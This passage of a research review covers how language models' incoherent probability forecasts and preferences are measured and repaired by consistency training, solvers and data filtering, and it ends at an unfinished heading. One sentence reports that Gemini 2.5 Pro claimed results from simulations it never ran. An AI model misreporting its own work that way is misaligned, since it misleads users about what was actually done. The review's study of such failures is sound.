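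How much a neutral option changes a model's measured utilities depends heavily on how researchers count the neutral answers. Suppose a hypothetical model picks A over B in 70 of 100 forced choices, which gives a Bradley–Terry utility gap of 0.85. With a neutral option, it picks A 45 times, B 5 times and neither 50 times. If each neutral answer counts as half a win for each side, A still wins 70% of the time and the gap is unchanged. If the neutral answers are discarded, A wins 90% of the remaining comparisons and the gap rises to 2.20, so the measured preference for A is much stronger even though the model chose A less often. Utility rankings should therefore always include the rate of neutral answers for each pair.

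A third option may also change how a model chooses between the first two. The Bradley–Terry model's usual extension to larger menus assumes that it doesn't. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this assumption by adding an investment that was worse than both originals. On an index where 1 means that the odds between the original two stayed the same, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. If the odds changed about fifteenfold, the score would be 0.122. An option to decline differs from an inferior investment, so its effect could be smaller or larger, but it's risky to assume that adding one leaves the choice between the original two unchanged.

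*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these effects. It tells a model that a user is indifferent between two options, such as vivid and muted finishes. The model then has to report the user's stated preference, choose one option for the user, or choose from a list that also includes indifference. Because the description and the options stay the same across the three tasks, comparing the answers can show whether a model failed to identify the user's indifference or identified it but didn't act on it.

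### A gap, several rankings or uncertainty

A model can fail the small-improvement test without having a gap in its preferences. Suppose it ranks the options A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half. It will always pick A+ over A, but it will split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B. We'd expect the same pattern if A and B were incomparable, even though each ranking here is complete.

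Chawla and colleagues, who proposed that models switch between rankings, tested the idea on 50 items in each of their four tasks. The models compared every possible pair several times, with four wordings of the prompt and both orders. The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In each ranking, the chance of picking $i$ over $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

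where $\theta_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $\alpha$ is the chance that the model just flips a coin. They included the coin flip because models sometimes refuse to choose in hard ethical cases and say that they are picking at random. But $\alpha$ is the same for every pair within a ranking, so the formula can't mark one particular pair as incomparable.

To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking, with or without the coin flip. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though the fits for several models used about three rankings or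 more, so the number of fitted rankings is weak evidence on its own.

Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings as a sign of conflicting values in the moral dilemmas and of confusion in the factual tasks. Their interpretation of the factual tasks is convincing. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like uncertainty rather than a conflict of values.

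The results on moral choices are less certain. The method found recognisable values in human answers to the same dilemmas, giving 59% of the weight to a ranking that protected children and pregnant women and 26% to one that protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the first. The rankings of the older Gemma 3 12B matched neither human ranking, and it's hard to say what values they would express. The method also finds several rankings where the only explanation is uncertainty about facts, so finding several in moral choices can't by itself establish a conflict of values.

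Switching between rankings also can't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking of the moral dilemmas, but its choices still broke the rule that any one ranking with independent noise must obey.

Independent noise is therefore a poor explanation, but noise that affects similar options together could still explain the choices, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model is unsure how much Maya enjoys music and makes a new guess each time it answers. The guess raises or lowers the value of both orchestra offers by the same amount, so the model can still pick the better one 90% of the time. But if the guesses vary by ten times as much as the raise is worth, the better offer beats a law job as good as the lower offer only about 54% of the time. The model's choices then look as though it can't compare the jobs, even though it has one set of values and is only uncertain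 about a fact.

Letting the model decline to choose could help distinguish these cases. A model that switches between complete rankings should almost always give a firm answer, whereas one that treats the jobs as incomparable should decline often, even after a small raise. A model that is unsure about Maya's tastes might also decline, but it should stop once it is told how much she enjoys music.

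## Experiments in training coherent probability judgments

Forecasts are easier to check than preferences because the predicted events either happen or don't. A researcher who trains a model to give coherent probabilities can test whether it contradicts itself less on new questions and whether it becomes more accurate. Comparing its answers before and after training would also show how far and in which direction each probability moved, but researchers have rarely reported this.

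### How incoherent current forecasts are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock market cases from late 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. The ranges combine into 14 events, such as a positive return. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate chat. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the Dutch-book penalty, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

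In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability to a small fall in a stock's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The two separate forecasts add up to only 78.33%. At these odds, a bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each of them, and a third against the combined event, makes 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, so making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. No newer model had a lower average profit than GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025.

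Random variation explains little of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only modestly. Its contradictions are therefore mostly stable, so removing them means changing answers it reliably gives.

The same model's forecasts were less coherent when the questions were more closely linked logically. In one test, every set had eight questions about returns on two days. In some sets, forecasts for combinations of the two days had to add up to a forecast for a single day. Incoherence was 0.0021 higher in these sets than in sets without that link, a difference about as large as the model's total incoherence in the basic test.

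Small changes to the prompt also affected coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but instructing it to count them and start from the resulting frequencies made them much less coherent. Irrelevant notes from the requester could raise incoherence about tenfold. The most harmful notes were one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was "around 70%" and one saying that the requester felt optimistic. When the model answered all 14 questions at once, almost all of the incoherence disappeared, which fits what Filbry and colleagues found about questions that share a chat.

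Dragonevskiy measured how much the format of a question affects the probabilities that small Qwen2.5 models give. Within a single format, the median incoherence was below 0.03. But when the models were asked about the same claim in a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question, the two probabilities differed by about 30 percentage points on average for the 1.5B model and 13 for the 7B model. The 7B model's good score within a format is also less impressive because the model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes the laws of probability easy to satisfy.

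### Self-training on a model's strongest beliefs

In an early experiment, reported in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) let small language models repair their own beliefs. They trained the models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences state only that one of 200 objects ranks above or below another. For each of 60 training sets, 15 simulated authors wrote texts, each expressing their own consistent ranking of the objects. These rankings partly agreed with one another. To measure a model's belief in a sentence, the researchers hid the word for "above" or "below" and recorded the probability the model gave to each.

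After this pretraining, some models broke the transitivity rule in more than 15% of the cases tested, although no author had contradicted themselves. Betz and Richardson then ran 300 steps of self-training. At each step, they prompted the model with sentences it strongly believed, kept the continuations it rated most probable, and trained it on those along with some of the original texts. If a model is confident that A ranks above B and B above C, it will tend to write that A ranks above C, and training on that sentence strengthens the belief.

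Coherence improved on random sentences from the roughly 80,000 in the language. Transitivity violations became rarer, and the order in which a model read two facts had less effect on its conclusions. Self-training didn't change the sum of the probabilities of a sentence and its negation, which was already about one. Models often still weren't certain of a conclusion after reading premises that implied it, mostly when they had given it a very low probability beforehand.

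Accuracy has no clear meaning here, because the authors disagreed about the rankings. Betz and Richardson didn't report how far the original beliefs moved during self-training, but the method favours strong beliefs, since only those become prompts.

The researchers also studied what happens when a model has to give up a strong belief. They introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors agreed on, then continued the self-training. The models came to believe the new sentence fully and adjusted related beliefs roughly as the laws of probability require, without becoming much less coherent. In another version, the researchers combined the new sentence with a fixed record of the model's earlier beliefs instead of newly generated texts. The model's probabilities then collapsed towards 0.5, and its transitivity violations more than quadrupled. At least in this simple language,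 training on a record of old beliefs was a poor way to preserve them when one had to change.

### Imitating a Bayesian forecaster

The laws of probability also govern how beliefs should change. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about time. Travellers who care mainly about price pick the cheapest flight in 90% of cases, and those who care mainly about time pick it in 30%. After the traveller picks the cheapest flight once, the probability that they care mainly about price rises from 50% to 75%.

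In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that applies this rule to 624 simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the program recommends one of three flights and is then given the one the traveller wanted. The researchers fine-tuned three models to imitate the program's recommendations and, for comparison, fine-tuned other copies of the models on the flights the travellers wanted. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights after one round and after five.

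| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The program's own accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. Its guesses were often wrong, especially in early rounds, yet training on them improved the models more than training on the correct answers did. This is probably because the correct answer depends on preferences the model can't yet infer, whereas the program's guess depends only on evidence the model has been given. The models trained on these guesses agreed with the program about 80% of the time, and the skill transferred to recommending hotels and online-shop products.

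This isn't consistency training in the strict sense, because the targets come from outside the model. They also determine the direction of change, moving the model's probabilities towards the program's. The program starts by treating every set of preferences as equally likely, including those of travellers who like long, expensive flights. A model that had learned from ordinary text that people usually prefer cheap flights might have to unlearn it. Qiu and colleagues mainly report accuracy and agreement with the program, neither of which can show whether this happened.

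In a later study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for these beliefs inside the Gemma model. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the program's beliefs from the network's internal activity. The probes worked on the middle layers of the fine-tuned models, and best on the one that had copied the program, but they detected almost nothing in the original model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have created these beliefs rather than repaired contradictory ones. The original model may still have had other expectations about travellers, which a probe for the program's beliefs wouldn't detect.

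Fine-tuning also changed how the model used its beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted the internal beliefs of the model trained to copy the program into the model trained on correct answers. The second model's recommendations improved, but not to the level of the first. The first model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on correct answers.

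Newer models may not need this training for problems they can work out explicitly. Filbry and colleagues had models identify fictional proteins from a series of noisy measurements, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Every model they tested updated its beliefs poorly without reasoning, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched a perfect Bayesian program on the simpler version of the task. The harder version had equations with no exact solution. On that version, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run, but it came close to the right answers once it could write and run code.

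### Training early answers towards later ones

Coherent beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If you are sure that by tonight you'll be 80% confident it will rain tomorrow, you should be 80% confident already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, which means that your current probability equals the average of the probabilities you expect to have later.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested it by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be its answers so far and $\theta_n$ the probabilities it gives to the options for its next answer. The property then requires, for any number of further answers $k$,

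$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1,\dots,A_n] = \theta_n$$

Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 60%. If choosing B raises that to 80% and choosing something else lowers it to 30%, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, as required. If choosing something else lowers it only to 50%, the average is 68%. The model's probability for B then rises on average, even though the only new information is its own answers.

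Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly its first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, and their training teaches the model to give those probabilities from the start. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\left(\bar{p}^{(k_2)},\, p^{(k_1)}\right)\right]$$

where $p^{(k)}$ is the model's average prediction for its $k$-th next answer and $H$ is cross-entropy, which for a given target is lowest when the prediction matches it. The bar means that training treats the later prediction as a constant, so each step pulls the early answer towards the later one and never the reverse.

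Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on a benchmark of commonsense questions. Drift fell sharply on a sample of questions from that benchmark and two others. The table shows how Llama's accuracy and calibration changed. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. Seed answers are the model's independent answers to the plain question, which the researchers then added to the prompt.

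| Method | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: calibration error | AI2-ARC: accuracy | AI2-ARC: calibration error | TinyMMLU: accuracy | TinyMMLU: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked once | 78.0 | 0.107 | 80.5 | 0.125 | 61.2 | 0.246 |
| Untrained, repeated, no seeds | 50.0 | 0.127 | 62.6 | 0.162 | 46.0 | 0.176 |
| Untrained, repeated, five seeds | 78.0 | 0.197 | 80.7 | 0.126 | 61.2 | 0.128 |
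| Trained, one seed | 78.0 | 0.114 | 81.5 | 0.194 | 62.3 | 0.123 |
| Trained, five seeds | 77.0 | 0.067 | 80.5 | 0.085 | 62.2 | 0.157 |

Training barely changed accuracy. With five seed answers, the trained model was better calibrated on all three benchmarks than the untrained model asked once, but with one seed answer it was worse calibrated on two of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing drift doesn't guarantee good calibration.

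The table also gives reason to doubt that a model's settled belief is its true one. When the untrained model answered commonsense questions repeatedly without seeds, the option it favoured over a long run was right on only half of them, compared with 78% when it answered once. Training early answers towards later ones could therefore, in principle, make a model worse. That didn't happen to the trained models in the table, but both had seed answers to steer them.

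Kim and colleagues didn't measure how far training moved the original probabilities. Their drift measure compares early and late predictions from the same model, not predictions before and after training. The loss pulls early predictions towards later ones, but training changes the later ones too, so we can't infer how the final probabilities compare with the original ones.

### Training against a bettor

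Dragonevskiy's full training objective combines a loss for answering factual questions, the profit of a bettor who looks for guaranteed gains, and the term mentioned earlier that ties probabilities to known truths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p-t)^2$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ were 0.3 and 0.5 in the main experiment. For a claim with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, the bettor's profit is $|p+q-1|/2$. For the same claim in two formats, the profit is half the difference between the two probabilities.

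When two answers contradict each other, the truth term largely determines which one training lowers, based on a label that someone supplied. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The profit term pushes both down with a slope of 0.15. If the claim is labeled true, the truth term pushes its probability up with a slope of 0.3 and the negation's down with a slope of 0.5. Leaving aside the task loss and the weights the two answers share, the claim's probability rises and the negation's falls. If the claim is labeled false, the reverse happens.

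Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way ten times and tested it on claims not used in training. The table compares it with the untrained model and with versions trained without the betting penalty.

| Training | Negation: median incoherence | Two formats: mean profit | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
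| Factual questions and truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| All three terms | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The truth term alone accounts for part of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement across formats, so the betting penalty has an effect of its own. The model also became more coherent on a rule the bettor never tested, that "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" together imply "A is larger than C".

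The result held for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. When Dragonevskiy used a new phrase for "not", the model's median incoherence rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of a version trained only on factual questions. In another experiment, the bettor was a small neural network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, and training against it removed about as much incoherence as before. Qwen2.5-7B was less stable, and one of its four runs collapsed on factual questions. Four later runs with a smaller $\lambda$ or a larger $\mu$ did not collapse.

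Dragonevskiy didn't report how far individual probabilities moved. The rise in accuracy shows that many of them moved towards the truth, but training on factual questions alone produced nearly as large a rise, so the pressure to be coherent probably wasn't the main cause. The training data also included claims about fictional objects, which had no truth label. Only the betting penalty acted directly on these claims, and the reported results don't show which way their probabilities moved. These claims are the closest counterpart here to questions about values, which often have no agreed answer to use as a label.

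### Coherence and accuracy

A forecaster that was certain of every outcome and always right would make coherent forecasts, so training for accuracy might produce coherence as a by-product. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on forecasting questions with known outcomes. They then ran ten consistency checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which measure how much a bettor could gain from contradictions between related forecasts.

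Violations fell by 15% overall, although the training hadn't targeted them. They fell by 75% on a check of whether the probability of two events both happening fits their separate probabilities, and by 33% on a check that compares different wordings of a question. But forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent with each other. This fits Dragonevskiy's finding that training only on factual questions made contradictions between claims and their negations worse.

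Partial progress towards accuracy can easily make a model less coherent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of not winning. If training raises the first number to 80% and leaves the second alone, and the candidate wins, the model has become more accurate, but its two probabilities now add up to 120%.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can produce good forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. A combination of seven runs reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger frontier models at the time. It also made a 10% return in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket.

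Chandak and colleagues report consistency as averages of violations, which don't show how far the original probabilities moved or in which direction. Since the reward came from real outcomes, we expect the forecasts to have moved towards the truth on average, but the forecasts involved in any particular contradiction may not have.

Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models differed about a hundredfold in coherence, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Accuracy had little room to vary because a stock's next-day return is very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who gave each of the 14 events its probability under that distribution would score about 0.205. More capable models may also be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons, so the correlation doesn't show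 that making a model coherent will make it more accurate.

Repairing forecasts directly is a better test, and it has given mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions between them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more accurate, nor reliably more consistent on other rules. Dragonevskiy moved an untrained Qwen model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims that appeared in two wordings.

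These results are compatible with the theorem that the right minimal repair improves the score whatever happens. The theorem covers the total score for all the related questions, while a user may care about only one of them. In the earlier rain example, if it rained, someone who had asked only about rain would have been better off with the original 0.7.

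## Algorithms that decide which contradictory statement or preference to change

In the forecasting experiments, training moved probabilities gradually, and usually nobody chose in advance which of two conflicting forecasts should change. Other methods use an explicit rule to choose which answer to change, then give the user the revised answers or train the model on them. With an explicit rule, we can check the common assumption that the model's more confident answer is the one kept.

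### Weighted repair of statements

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) resolves contradictions among the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model, without retraining it. Macaw answered yes/no questions about animals and plants and gave a confidence for each answer. The researchers supplied 2,612 weighted logical links, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Flipping an answer adds a penalty equal to Macaw's confidence in it, and breaking a link adds a penalty equal to the link's weight. A weighted MaxSAT solver then finds the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

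Suppose a model accepts that whales are mammals (confidence 0.9), that whales are fish (0.7) and that whales have gills (0.6). Two links, each with a weight of 1, encode the rules that no mammal is a fish and that no mammal has gills.

| Answers after the repair | Cost of flips | Cost of broken links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reject only "fish" | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
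| Reject "fish" and "gills" | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Reject only "mammals" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The solver rejects "whales are mammals", the model's most confident answer, because the other two answers together outweigh it. Without the question about gills, the solver would have rejected "whales are fish" instead. If each link had a weight of only 0.3, it would have left both contradictions in place. Kassner and colleagues chose their weights by testing them on facts with known answers, so the rule relied partly on outside labels.

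The solver raised the share of applicable links that Macaw's answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Macaw's mistakes were unusually easy to repair. It accepted 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. When Macaw called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, including that a pine is a tree.

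The same mechanism can change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Each of those two answers was only weak evidence that a rat is a cat, but together they were enough for the solver to flip the correct answer.

People had to collect BeliefBank's links by hand. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, instead used a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, multiplies scores instead of adding penalties. An accepted answer with probability $p$ contributes its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and a broken link with probability $r$ contributes $1-r$. ConCoRD chooses the set of answers with the highest product. In one example, a model's top answer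 for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. ConCoRD keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and switches to the model's second choice, Kabul, for Afghanistan.

Using odds gives very confident answers more influence. In the whale example, rejecting "mammals" would lower the score by a factor of 9, while rejecting both "fish" and "gills" would lower it by a factor of only 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. ConCoRD would therefore keep "whales are mammals", although the model's confidence in each statement is the same as before.

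ConCoRD raised the F1 score of one version of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. It also had a built-in bias against beliefs with many consequences. An implication holds whenever its premise is false, so rejecting one belief satisfies every implication that starts from it. ConCoRD can therefore reject a belief because a few of its consequences look false, even if most look true. Mitchell and colleagues added a correction that favours keeping a belief together with its true consequences, which consistently improved the results.

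*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system, REFLEX, in which the model supplies its own reasons for each possible answer and the links between them. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions, but accuracy changed by at most one point. The solver corrected some answers and made others wrong. When asked which animal gives live birth, the model rated both giraffes and spiders as correct, with more confidence in spiders, but the solver rejected spiders. On another question, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water. However, it also gave high confidence to two false statements that together implied they can, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

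### Deductive Closure Training

These systems leave the model itself unchanged and repair its answers each time. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used a similar rule to choose training data for Llama 2 7B. The method has four steps:

1. Collect "seed" statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model.
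2. Ask the model for statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, and find the most probable way of labelling them all true or false without a conflict.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, the training data can also include the rejected statements, marked as false.

If $t_j$ is the label given to statement $r_j$, the third step chooses

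$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

where $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels fit together and 0 if they don't. Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", which the model considers 60% likely to be true. It then writes the contradicting statement "Country music originated in the United States" and considers that 80% likely. Keeping the seed and rejecting its rival scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Doing the reverse scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the model trains on the American origin.

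With only two statements, the method keeps the one the model is more confident in. But the consistency check covers only the links between the seed and the other statements, so the others can contradict each other. Suppose the model considers a seed 80% likely and each of four rival claims 60% likely. Keeping the seed scores 0.8 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.020, and rejecting it scores 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.026. The method therefore rejects the seed and labels all four rivals true, even if each names a different country.

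Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. These are the results when the model wrote its own seeds:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on likely seeds only | 80.0% |
| Full method without the consistency check | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

The consistency check therefore helped. But the full method wasn't significantly better than training on the seeds to which the model already assigned a high probability, so the implications and contradictions may have added little.

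Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method, which trains a model on its own statements, makes the model more accurate under two conditions. The model must answer the seed questions correctly with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply its chance of answering a related question correctly by at least $1/p^*$. If that chance starts at 40%, a correct seed answer must raise it to at least 50% when $p^*$ is 0.8, and to 100% when $p^*$ is 0.4. The guarantee is therefore of little use on topics where the model is usually wrong.

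When developers trust the source of a seed, they label it true regardless of the model's own judgment, and the method discards everything that contradicts it. If the statement about the United Kingdom were a trusted seed, the model would train on that statement and on consequences such as "The UK is famous for country music". The method would discard the true statement about the United States from the training data, however confident the model was in it.

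Akyürek and colleagues ran this experiment with false facts from the MQuAKE benchmark, testing whether the model could answer questions that required combining a false fact with other knowledge. With ten false facts, a model fine-tuned on the facts alone gave the answer that followed from them 0.7% of the time. Training on the facts' implications as well raised this to 20.0%, and asking the model to recall related facts before writing the implications raised it to 41.7%. With 1,000 false facts, the best version reached only 15.4%.

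A false seed can also introduce errors that don't follow from it. When given the false seed that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport, the model inferred that he was born in Finland. Only about a third of the implications that Akyürek and colleagues checked by hand followed strictly from the seeds. They warn that people could use the method to train models to produce logically consistent misinformation.

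### Training only on answers that already agree

A common method, fine-tuning only on answers that pass a consistency check, avoids deciding which of two contradictory statements to change. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) studies models that contradict their own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked what 7+8 is, but called "7+8=15" false. Li and colleagues call the prompt for an answer the generator and the prompt for checking it the validator. To stop a model from passing by approving everything, they sometimes used a generator prompt that requested a wrong answer, or a validator prompt that had the model choose between two options in random order.

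The experiment tested Alpaca-30B, an open model, on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and replying to harmful questions. Each round of training used only the cases in which the generator and validator agreed, and the second round used the new model's answers. Prompting the model to work through the arithmetic step by step raised agreement from 60% to 65% before any training, and two rounds of training raised it to 93%. Training on all the answers, including those where the two disagreed, gave no improvement.

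BeliefBank's solver would have had to choose whether to change ChatGPT's "15" or its "false". The filter instead removes the whole case, so the model never trains on either answer. Its later behaviour in such cases depends on how it generalises from the cases where its answers were already consistent.

When a filter keeps only the cases where the generator and validator agree, training on those cases often changes the weaker of the two more. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and the validator 60%, the validator picks between two options, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on the right answer in 54% of cases and on the wrong one in 4%, so 93% of the cases the filter keeps are right. A model that learned perfectly from these cases would gain 3 percentage points in accuracy as a generator and 33 as a validator. But if the generator and validator share a misconception,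 the filter always lets it through.

After three rounds of training on trivia, Alpaca-30B's validator was right 69.6% of the time, up from 65.4%, while its generator barely improved. On arithmetic, the filter raised the share of correct generator answers in the training data from 66% to 83%, and training improved both the generator and the validator. But a model can also remain consistent while becoming less accurate. In one task, the model had to change a single number in an equation to reach a new total. Generator accuracy rose from 44% to 63% in the first round and fell back to 48% by the third, although agreement stayed at 97% from the second round to the third.

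Results for the smaller Alpaca-7B show more clearly that either side can lose accuracy. The generator's trivia score measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones, and the table's other scores are percentages.

| Task | Generator | Validator | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 39.3 → 36.9 | 53.9 → 62.3 | 50.4 → 86.4 |
| Changing an equation | 14.6 → 19.6 | 76.3 → 72.7 | 52.9 → 77.9 |
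| Trivia | 62.6 → 50.4 | 59.8 → 75.3 | 68.5 → 75.6 |
| Staying in character | 46.0 → 50.0 | 84.4 → 90.8 | 58.3 → 64.8 |

The trivia result is hard to explain if the stronger side always wins. The validator started at 59.8% on a two-option question, where guessing gives 50%, while the generator scored 62.6 without any options. The validator was therefore hardly stronger, yet the generator's score fell by 12 points.

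### Repairing comparisons between options

For preferences, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, first measured three kinds of consistency:

- **Transitivity:** how often a random group of items, usually five, contains no cycle. If a model chose at random, only 12% of groups of five would pass.
- **Commutativity:** how often the model picks the same item when the two swap places in the prompt.
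- **Negation invariance:** how often the model gives opposite answers when asked which item is better and which is worse.

When Llama 3 8B compared summaries, it scored 91.0% on transitivity but only 48.9% on negation. Asking models to reason first lowered transitivity on this task for all ten models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have applied different standards in different comparisons. But in Ajayi and colleagues' later tests of GPT-5.4 models, reasoning usually helped.

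To make Llama 3 8B more consistent, the researchers repaired its training data, which consisted of people's comparisons of summaries. The comparisons were already quite consistent, so they first reversed a random 10% to imitate noisier data. They then scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appeared in. Ranking the summaries by score gave a new set of comparisons without any cycles.

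Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The scores are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. The repair reverses the preference for C over A and replaces the preference for B over C with a tie. It also adds preferences for B and C over D, although nobody compared them. Without D, the other three would all tie, so A's win over D, an unrelated summary, determines which preference the repair reverses. Unlike the minimal repair of the earlier A–B–C cycle, this method counts only wins and losses, not how strong each preference is.

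The order in which a program processes results is even less relevant, but it can affect Elo ratings, which chess players use. If A beats both B and C, that order determines whether B or C ranks higher.

The table shows how training affected Llama 3 8B. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
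| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, plus negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Training on human comparisons produced most of the gain in transitivity, and the repair added another 3.5 points. Only training on negated questions improved negation. Agreement with people barely changed after the repair, and the same was true on a second dataset about search results.

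The repair also increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900, which may have helped. When Liu and colleagues used equal amounts of data, transitivity still rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. That fall may be mostly due to chance, because the test set contained only 200 examples and the model trained on noisy comparisons scored differently in the two experiments, with 70.3% and 71.3% on agreement and 88.4% and 79.6% on commutativity.

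We can't tell from these results whether the repair restored the preferences that the researchers had reversed, because they don't report how many it recovered. The rule also selected among people's comparisons, not the model's own preferences, and the model then learned the result.

### Which answer gives way in practice

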